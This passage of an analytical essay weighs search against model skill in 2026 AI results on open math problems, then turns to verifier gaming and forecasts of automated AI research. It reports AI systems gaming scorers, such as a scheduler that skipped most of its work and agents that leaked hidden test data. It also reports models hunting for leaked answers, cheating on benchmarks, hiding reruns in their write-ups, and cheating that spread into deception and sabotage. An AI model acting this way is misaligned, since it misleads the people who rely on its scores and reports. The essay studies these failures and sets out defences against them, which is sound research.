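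*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 70% figure counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, so it is not the score of any single system. If the systems were equally good and their successes independent, each would need only a 26% chance per problem for the four to reach 70% together, whereas each would have scored 70% if they all solved the same seven problems. This kind of count is closer to coverage with four attempts than to pass@1.

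A third batch followed in October with five systems, but the organizers had changed both the problems and the scoring. A difference in scores between the two batches would not measure a change in skill.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. One result was the construction of a non-sofic group, which settled a central question in group theory. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result.

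In its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". This could be the total or the cost of each solution. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean less than $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent as much on without finding a solution.

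OpenAI may have tried about 500 problems, according to a rumour that the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on in *OpenAI, updated* (2026). Calegari did not know how close his unnamed source was to the company, but he found the figure plausible.

If the rumour is right, the success rate was about 2%. The following estimates assume that OpenAI spent as much on each failure as on each success. If the ten successful attempts cost $2,000 in total, each attempt cost $200 and each solution cost $10,000 including failures, the same as in the Erdős benchmark run. If each successful attempt cost $2,000, each solution cost $100,000 including failures. Both estimates could be too high, because a commenter on the blog had heard that OpenAI was also holding back many other results.

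### Four thousand problems in October

OpenAI disclosed more about its next large release, on 6 October. It published 722 papers on 372 problems and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

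The model thus made some progress on 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of these 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions come to about 234, or 6% of the problems tried.

The final number may be lower. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). For results without a Lean proof, even a low rate of accepting flawed arguments matters a good deal. If 3,700 failed attempts each had a 1% chance of producing a convincing but wrong paper, about 37 such papers would be among the results.

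Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 problems had cost that much, the total would be $0.4 million to $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. But failures may well have cost more than successes. In Astra's benchmark run, a failed attempt cost more than twice as much as either official success, because failed attempts continue until the budget runs out.

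The October results came mostly from trying many problems, so they depended less on repeated attempts at each one than the number of papers might suggest. If the model made one attempt at each problem, its average chance of fully solving one was about 6%. A single prompt doesn't prove that there was only one attempt, since a developer can send the same prompt several times. An agent can also try and abandon many ideas in three hours.

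The 6% also depends on which problems were on the list. Leech and colleagues contrast the October release's rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A larger share of hard problems could explain the drop without any change in the model. To compare the October model with Astra, someone would have to run both on the same problems.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much mathematical guidance the model received for the others. It also released summaries of the model's reasoning for those ten.

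The papers document some of the overlap with earlier work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two very different problems. The solutions also drew on a paper he had co-written and another mathematician's extension of it. Sauer still called both solutions deeply creative.

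His example shows why overlap is hard to score. The trick already existed, but the model had to recognize that it applied to problems where its inventor had not used it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range between reproducing a published solution and combining known techniques in a new way. Training on the literature raises the chance that a model proposes such a combination, so this kind of overlap is part of its skill. The same success would be much less impressive if the training data contained a complete solution.

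### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI departed from its standard procedure for the most striking result in the October release. The 199-page paper on this result is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a region near real part 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computation. An average for computation per result can hide a few results that depended on a much larger search.

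OpenAI had also used a much larger search a month earlier for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, checked in Lean, that it can. The search involved 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). If every agent worked the whole time, that is about a century of agent time. A later TechSpot article puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars.

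OpenAI also searched across problems, starting agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The scale of the effort doesn't show how much of it was necessary. Perhaps a hundred agents would have succeeded nine times out of ten, or 10,000 would usually have failed. OpenAI could find out by repeating the search with the same model and fewer agents.

The choice of problem also drew on outside information. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. Such a rumour can justify a large search even if it contains no mathematics, because news of a solution is evidence that another attempt is worth funding, even when a long series of failures had suggested that the problem was out of reach.

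The independence of OpenAI's proof from other work is in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer his question about training. If the model had learned from those sessions, some of its apparent skill on this problem would have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work.

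In November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Calegari, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), read the announcement partly as a record of the interaction between Alpöge and the model. He thought Alpöge was perhaps better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. He did not know how much of this came from skill with the systems and how much from access to better models and more computation, but supposed both contributed.

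The Riemann proof thus depended on a person's skill as well as the model's skill and the number of attempts. A mathematician who abandons a hopeless approach early, or suggests a useful lemma, can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. An experimenter could measure this contribution by giving several mathematicians the same model and budget, and also running the model with only the problem statement. FrontierMath Erdős gives the model only the problem statement, so its results, though much smaller, are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

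### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

If models succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, that would be some evidence that search is important. A counterexample is often hard to find but easy to check, so a system can test many candidates with little compute. In July, a model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, though brute force probably could not have found it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed the idea in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), shortly after OpenAI's August announcement. He observed that almost all the most famous problems that models had solved by then had been settled by counterexamples. His examples included the unit distance conjecture, the question of non-sofic groups and the Jacobian conjecture. But he also noted that models can prove difficult statements, and he doubted that the division between proofs and counterexamples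 is clear enough to support a theory.

Gowers's example is Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that for every N, there is a larger odd number that is not a sum of three primes. Vinogradov's theorem gives an N for which this fails, so N is formally a counterexample. Nobody would call it that, because the difficult part is showing that every large odd number is a sum of three primes, and the value of N hardly matters. Gowers concludes that a definition has to consider which object in the statement the mathematician is really working to find. A convincing theory would also have to explain why models would be especially good at finding such objects.

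Erdős conjecture #74 shows the same difficulty. It is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The conjecture says that a graph can have an infinite chromatic number even if any n of its points need only two colours after at most f(n) of the lines between them are deleted. Here f(n) can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly.

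Adamczewski and Bloom classify Astra's solution as a disproof by counterexample, which is formally correct because it gives a function f for which no such graph exists. But most of the solution is a proof that every graph satisfying the condition for this f needs at most three colours, so a system could not have found it by generating graphs and testing them one at a time.

Later results also weaken the idea that models mostly find counterexamples. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Astra proved three of its five Erdős conjectures and disproved two. Among the most famous problems, the Navier–Stokes solution resembles a counterexample because it shows that smooth motion can break down. But Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about infinitely many zeros.

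These shares don't show which kind of problem models are better at. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results, which would be a high share if only 5% of the 4,000 October problems had one, but a low share if half did. Mathematicians may also have left more counterexamples to find, because those who believe a conjecture usually try to prove it. A model that tries to disprove it may be exploring ideas that few people have pursued.

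A fairer test would use problems with known but unpublished answers, as First Proof does, and include equal numbers of true and false statements. The model would have to decide which to prove and which to refute. If it did much better on the false statements with the same budget, an experimenter could vary the number of attempts to see whether search explains the difference.

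## How search finds and exploits flaws in the verifier

Many of the mathematical results of 2026 came with Lean proofs, and a search is very unlikely to get an invalid proof past a Lean checker. Most verifiers are easier to exploit. If a verifier doesn't check everything the task requires, a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep some that score well without doing the task. Researchers call this *verifier gaming*, or reward hacking. Random errors also let an occasional wrong answer through, but a candidate that exploits a systematic flaw will usually pass again if someone reruns the same check.

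A blind search can find a flaw in the verifier by chance, and selection then keeps the result. More attempts make this more likely. A capable model can also work out how the harness scores its answers and aim for a high score instead of doing the task. Greater skill can increase this risk, although it also reduces the need to cheat.

### A scheduler that skipped its work

Oved and colleagues compared three harnesses on five tasks, one of which was scheduling database transactions. A program receives three workloads of 100 transactions each and orders the transactions in each workload so that they finish quickly. The verifier checked that the transactions in a schedule formed a valid sequence, but not that the schedule included all 100. The table describes the best program from 40 runs of each harness.

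| Harness | Transactions scheduled | Finishing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's winner scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. It scored about four times as high as any earlier result.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this shortcut. At that rate, the chance that at least one run finds it is 5% with one run, 14% with three and 87% with 40. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17% per run. Even so, the usual one to three runs would probably have missed a flaw like this one.

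The two runs also inflated AdaEvolve's average score per run, which was 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both runs scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

A blind search could easily find this flaw, because leaving out part of the input is a common programming error and here it raised the score. But the model may instead have noticed that the verifier did not count the transactions. We can't tell which happened from the scores, because they are the same either way.

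### Why quality can fall as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are selected using a flawed score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then used best-of-N to pick the answer with the highest score from a small model, and measured that answer's quality with the large model.

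To measure how strongly best-of-N selects, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose we rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winning answer:

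∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This grows slowly, from 5.9 for 1,000 attempts to 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true quality of the chosen answer, relative to an average one, followed

d · (α − β·d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises with d until d = α/(2β), then falls because the β term grows faster. It returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. For example, if quality peaks at 100 attempts, about 74% of the gain remains at 10,000 attempts and none remains at about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

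The winner's curse alone doesn't usually produce such a fall. For quality to fall, the verifier has to overrate some of the answers that get the very highest scores. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. Strong selection then favours extremely long answers, where extra length no longer makes an answer better.

Gao and colleagues also compared two proposer models of different sizes. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between score and quality was nearly the same, so the more skilled model exploited the score about as much as the other. Neither model was capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

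### Later tests of over-optimisation

The same rise and fall in quality appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d · (α − β·log d), also fitted the paper's results well, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

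*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) argues that under best-of-N, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise then fall, fall then rise, or move in one direction throughout. A developer who knows the true quality of a sample of answers can therefore search for the best N. The limit of one change seems to require a fairly simple relation between score and quality. If a verifier overrates some fairly good answers and also a few at the very top, quality could change direction several times.

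A common safeguard is to penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The score can then rise without limit while the answers remain no better than the original model's. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors. A scoring program with a bug can make much larger errors. In the AgentDiscover study, one gave a score of 200 million on a task where the exact answer scores 0.727.

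Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more selection a better-trained reward model can withstand. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further search brings little or no gain and may do harm. Because K is close to log N − 1, the useful number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

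They tested how gains depend on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and up to 8,192 attempts per prompt. Growth proportional to √log M fitted the best gains well, though log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward models. Either way, gains grow slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

### Flaws in published evaluators

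When Farahbakhsh and colleagues prepared tasks from earlier work for AgentDiscover, they found that several of the scoring programs accepted outputs that were not solutions. The table lists three examples.

| Task | What the scoring program failed to ensure | Score without the flaw | Score with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing noise from a signal | The output has the required length | 0.727 (exact answer) | 0.926 |
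| Reordering a table to save computation | The output contains the original rows | 0.737 (best honest result) | 0.994 |
| Balancing work across processors | The test data stays hidden | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Even with the length check corrected, the signal task's score rewards smoothness so heavily that an over-smoothed signal can beat the exact answer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept this scoring rule to compare their results with earlier ones, so a higher score on this task may not reflect a better solution.

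In the balancing task, a program has to prepare for a workload it has not seen. The search agents found two ways to get that workload. The first was to have submitted code read the private data, which the scoring program allowed and a filter for suspicious words did not prevent. The second was to have the code print information, which the scoring program returned as feedback that later candidates could use. The second method took several coordinated steps, so it looks much more like a model aiming at the score than like luck.

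The search for quantum codes by Cruz-Benito and colleagues went wrong without any sign of intent. Their fast method for estimating a code's distance gave only an upper limit, which was sometimes twelve times too high. Because the rating kd²/n squares the distance, a twelvefold error raises the rating 144-fold. One code with n = 360 and k = 40 had a true distance of 2, which gives a rating of 0.44. Its estimated distance of 24 gives a rating of 64, far above the 12 of a well-known good code.

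The researchers had added a filter to discard implausible distances, but it used the same estimates and let this code through. In later runs, an exact method checked the most promising codes during the search. Exact checks are usually too slow to confirm every good candidate, but they can reject the worst ones, because they expose a distance of 2 in under a second.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that an evolutionary search had written CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics processors) that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that some of them didn't work as described. The company explained that a memory flaw in its evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it revised its claims.

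### Models that aim at the score

Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability p and, when it can't, games the verifier successfully with probability g. The share of accepted answers that come from gaming is

(1 − p)g / (p + (1 − p)g).

With g = 10%, this share is 1% on tasks the model solves nine times in ten, 47% on tasks it solves one time in ten, and 91% on tasks it solves one time in a hundred. So if g stays the same, a more skilled model games the verifier less on any given task. But people will also give it harder tasks, and a better understanding of the verifier may raise g.

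In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, with the real solutions removed and the network blocked. Nearly every model still looked for leaked answers, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched only the project's history, while others also searched the whole disk for hidden tests or newer code. Models rarely looked for leaked answers on the easier problems.

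These attempts could not succeed, so the study measures how often models try to cheat, not how much they gain from it. Its mildest category also includes commands that engineers use in ordinary work. Gui argues that the behaviour is a shortcut the models learned from training environments that leaked answers, not a sign of intelligence.

A model may also recognise the test and look for the answers, which a blind search would be very unlikely to do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark a question came from and looked for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

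Measured rates of gaming vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks, so a skilled model need not game often. However, MIRI cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which the next version, Opus 4.6, tried to game the verifier in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of software tasks called MirrorCode. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

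Gaming can make a capability score almost meaningless. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. MIRI reports that the reviewer judged 63% of the successful repairs to be known solutions that Opus had retrieved. Opus might have solved some of these tasks without a solution to copy, so subtracting all of them from its score would probably understate its skill.

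METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate from the same runs ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating.

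*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, that would fit the idea that gaming depends heavily on training and does not simply rise with skill.

The measured rate of gaming also depends on how researchers count it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides confirmed cases of gaming by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all attempts would give a model that never passes a gaming rate of zero. Failing the hidden tests doesn't prove gaming, because an honest solution can have a bug that the visible tests miss. ImpossibleBench avoids part of this problem by changing the tests to contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by gaming or by writing special cases for the tests.

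### Training on a flawed verifier

RLVR can train a model to repeat an exploit that search first found by chance. It makes accepted attempts more likely, including those that exploit a flaw in the verifier. On a problem that the model can't solve, these are the only attempts accepted. If 1% of attempts at such a problem exploit a flaw, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one exploit, and in those groups training favours only the exploit. The hardest problems, from which the model would otherwise learn nothing, can then train it to exploit the verifier.

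Models that learn to game one verifier can also do so on other tasks. *Countdown-Code* trained models in a deliberately flawed environment, which they learned to game, and then tested them on HumanEval's short Python tasks. All the models gamed HumanEval more after this training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, had the highest rate, gaming 41% of its solutions that passed the visible tests.

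Learning to exploit a verifier can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model first read documents about ways of gaming tests and then trained on real coding environments with known flaws. When the model learned to game them, it also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage code for safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model continued to game the tests. The wider misbehaviour may therefore depend on how the model interprets its cheating as well as on the cheating itself.

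Training a model to have good values does not necessarily prevent it from gaming the verifier. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave some versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, *character training*, which teaches a model to follow written rules or values. It then trained the versions with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The character-trained versions also learned to game the tests, as measured on ImpossibleBench and another set of exploitable tasks. Relying on the model's character instead of fixing the verifier is therefore risky.

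### Isolated scoring and held-out checks

Isolated scoring keeps candidate programs away from the code that grades them. In AgentDiscover, the server copies each submitted program into a separate environment, runs it there, and calculates the score in a different process. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also removed private data from that environment and stopped returning printed output to the agents.

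These measures prevent tampering and leaks but don't fix an incomplete check. The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions would get the same score even in perfect isolation. The verifier also has to check that the output is complete and in the right form, which requires someone to write down all of the task's unstated requirements.

A held-out check tests the program chosen by the search on data or requirements that the search never used. It catches programs that fit the visible tests too closely, but it fails if it has the same gap as the original check. It also gets weaker with use, because every score returned to the search reveals a little about the hidden data. A held-out check works best when a developer uses it on only a few final candidates and keeps the results from the model.

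### Re-scoring winners and reviewing outliers

Retesting the winning candidate with the same verifier removes luck but not a systematic flaw in the verifier. Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best scheduling program from each run because the workloads were random. The program that skipped almost everything passed again because the new evaluations used the same incomplete check. In the quantum-code study, the second test helped because it calculated the code's distance by a different method.

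Human review works well when a score is implausibly high, because a fourfold jump, for example, gives the reviewer an obvious reason to read the program. A score above that of the exact answer also shows that something is wrong with the candidate or the scoring rule. But OpenEvolve's best scheduler skipped about 45 transactions and beat the legitimate one by only 13%, so a reviewer who looked only at extreme scores could easily miss it. Reviewers would catch more of these cases if they also read some winning programs with unremarkable scores.

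Once people find a flaw, they can repair the verifier and continue the search. For reward models, this means collecting new human judgements on the answers that the search now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·log k to the final quality. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the rounds do not interfere with each other, and they did not test the prediction. Collecting new judgements also can't correct flaws that the human judges share.

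### What Comparator requires

Comparator, the proof checker behind FrontierMath Erdős, is designed for submitters who may be trying to cheat. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, maintains it. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the theorem and every definition its statement relies on must be identical to those in the trusted copy. Otherwise a submission could redefine a term and make the conjecture trivial. Comparator also allows only Lean's standard axioms, which excludes proofs that assume the result or leave a step unfinished. The kernel replays the complete proof from scratch, so the verdict doesn't depend on what happened on the agent's computer.

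The model works in one container and Comparator checks the proof in another. Neither container has network access, and only the text of the proof passes between them, so changing the tools in the first container doesn't help the model pass the check. Compiling a Lean file can run code, so Comparator compiles each submission in a separate sandbox and decides whether to accept the proof outside that sandbox.

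Few other verifiers come close to this standard. HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems, accepts some formulas because they agree with a known value to many digits. It needs a language model to reject answers that simply contain the number, so its reliability depends on that model's judgement. Comparator needs no such judge, but it works only for tasks that people can state completely in Lean. A request for a faster scheduler or a useful research idea would first need a precise definition of success, and the search could exploit any mistake in that definition.

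## What the split implies for forecasts of automated research

AI companies are trying to automate AI research, though much of it lacks the precise definition of success that a Lean proof has. Better AI systems could then help build their successors, so forecasters want to know how much progress might speed up. Their answers depend partly on whether past progress came from search or from skill.

### Two forecasting models

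If progress comes from search, developers get better results from the same model by paying for more attempts. On a varied set of problems, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of k, the number of attempts. If it falls as k^(−0.3), halving it takes about ten times as many attempts (2^(1/0.3)). Going from 40% failures to 5% takes three halvings, or about a thousand times as many attempts. A laboratory that tripled its search budget every year would need more than six years to get there.

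If progress comes from skill, each new model is more likely to succeed on a given attempt at the same price. Suppose the chance of success per attempt on hard problems rises tenfold every year. This has about the same effect as making ten times as many attempts, so the failure rate halves each year. It falls from 40% to 5% in three years on the same budget, and a result that once took a $10,000 search then costs about $10.

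The two forecasts differ most when spending stops growing. If progress comes from search, it then stops too, unless attempts or checks get cheaper, and it never extends to work that nobody can check. If progress comes from skill, it continues, and it also helps people who make only one attempt. Real progress comes from both, and developers can train on the results of one year's search to improve a model's skill the next year. Skill that improves while running costs stay fixed may therefore still depend on growing search budgets during training.

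### Telling the two apart

The most direct test of whether models are becoming more skilled is whether pass@1 rises from one model to the next at a fixed cost per attempt. The cost has to stay fixed because a reasoning model can search within a single attempt. Evaluators can also give an old model the new model's budget. If the old model catches up, the improvement came from spending more.

Falling prices are evidence for the skill model, since more search can't make the same result cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. But part of the fall comes from cheaper computation.

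METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence about research. In this randomized trial, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot and covered one easily measured task. It held human time fixed, so the result shows greater model skill only if Fable 5 did not also use much more computation.

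Faster progress on checkable tasks is weak evidence about whether gains come from search or model skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can verify answers. Search and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) both work best in these fields, so both forecasting models predict this pattern. The pattern does suggest caution about extending the trend to research that is hard to check.

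### The price of an experiment

A laboratory with $1 million can run 100 experiments that cost $10,000 each. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, it needs

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.95,

which gives a p of about 3%. The table repeats the calculation for four kinds of research. The costs are only illustrative and include both the model's work and the check.

| Task | Check | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $1 million | p needed |
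|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Test its output and time it | $10 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| Proving a theorem | Run a proof checker | $300 | 3,333 | 0.09% |
| Improving a training method | Train a model and test it | $10,000 | 100 | 3% |
| Choosing a research question | Carry out the project and judge the result | $250,000 | 4 | 53% |

Cheaper models help much more with some research tasks than with others. A proof checker costs almost nothing to run, so nearly all the money spent searching for a proof pays for the model's work, and a tenfold fall in token prices allows almost ten times as many attempts on the same budget. But if the model's work accounts for $300 of a $10,000 training experiment, the same fall in prices raises the number of attempts only from 100 to about 103.

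Training experiments can cost more than $10,000. OpenRSI, a project that tests research agents on model development, lists three sample tasks that take 5,815 to 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a common AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, each run would cost about $12,000 to $42,000.

Checks also differ in reliability. A kernel's speed is easy to measure again, but the result of a training run varies with the random seed, and repeating the run takes as much compute as the first one. If 3% of the methods tried work and all of those pass the check, but 5% of the useless methods also pass by chance, only about 38% of the apparent improvements are real. There may be no agreed check for whether a research question is worth pursuing, because experts disagree and a question's value can take years to become clear.

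Researchers can test more ideas on the same budget by trying them on small models first. If only 0.5% of ideas work, 100 full experiments at $10,000 each have a 39% chance of finding at least one that does. A $500 small-model test that passes every good idea and 10% of bad ones would lower the average cost per idea to $1,545. The same budget would then cover 647 ideas, raising the chance of success to 96%. This works only if results on small models predict results on large ones, because an idea that helps only at full scale would fail the first test.

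### How far one fast part speeds up the whole

Only some research work is easy to check. Suppose 70% of a project's time goes to easily checked work, such as writing code and tuning programs, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37 of its original time, so it runs 1/0.37, or 2.7, times as fast. Even if the easily checked part took no time, the project would run only 1/0.3, or 3.3, times as fast.

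The other 30% of the work now takes up 81% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

The calculation assumes that the two kinds of work happen one after the other, that each project still needs the same amount of both, and that the uncheckable part takes as long as before. The last assumption may be too optimistic, because someone has to review what the AI produces. If review takes a tenth of the project's original time, the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 2.1.

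The main objection is that people rearrange their work when part of it becomes faster. A researcher who can run ten times as many experiments may use them to settle questions that used to require careful thought. If researchers still spend 70% of their time on checkable work, they get ten times as much of it done. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard economic model that keeps those time shares fixed, output rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or 5.0, and has no ceiling as the speedup grows. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, makes the related point that people will probably improve the quality of the work that remains for them.

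The 70% is also an assumption. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. OpenAI used this list to classify what its coding agents produce. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output in August 2026, but that fraction doesn't measure how much of the researchers' own time planning takes.

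### AI systems doing AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method invented by humans. SDPO trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen it. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, and neither had internet access.

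GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count. That fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded gains from rerunning near-identical experiments, and even the remaining gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its method produced none. Both models knew that their reruns would inflate the scores, yet their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or omitted them, so people had to check every result.

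Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several negative experiments. So besides having a good idea, a model has to implement it well and recognize that a bug may have caused a failed experiment.

This study provides little evidence about how often a model would succeed with a larger budget, because it covers one invention and 3,000 GPU-hours allow only a limited number of experiments. The comparison would also be fairer to the models if the human baseline included the many projects that led to nothing comparable, and not only SDPO, a published success.

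OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures on its own researchers' use of agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count only tasks the agents finished without human intervention.

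The improvement could reflect skill, spending or a change in the tasks. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The median researcher's daily agent use also rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices, but researchers may have delegated more tasks rather than spent more on each. To separate skill from spending, a forecaster would need the cost per completed task for a fixed set of tasks.

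Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code to run and serve models. Such code is fairly easy to test, so a good verifier evidently doesn't guarantee success.

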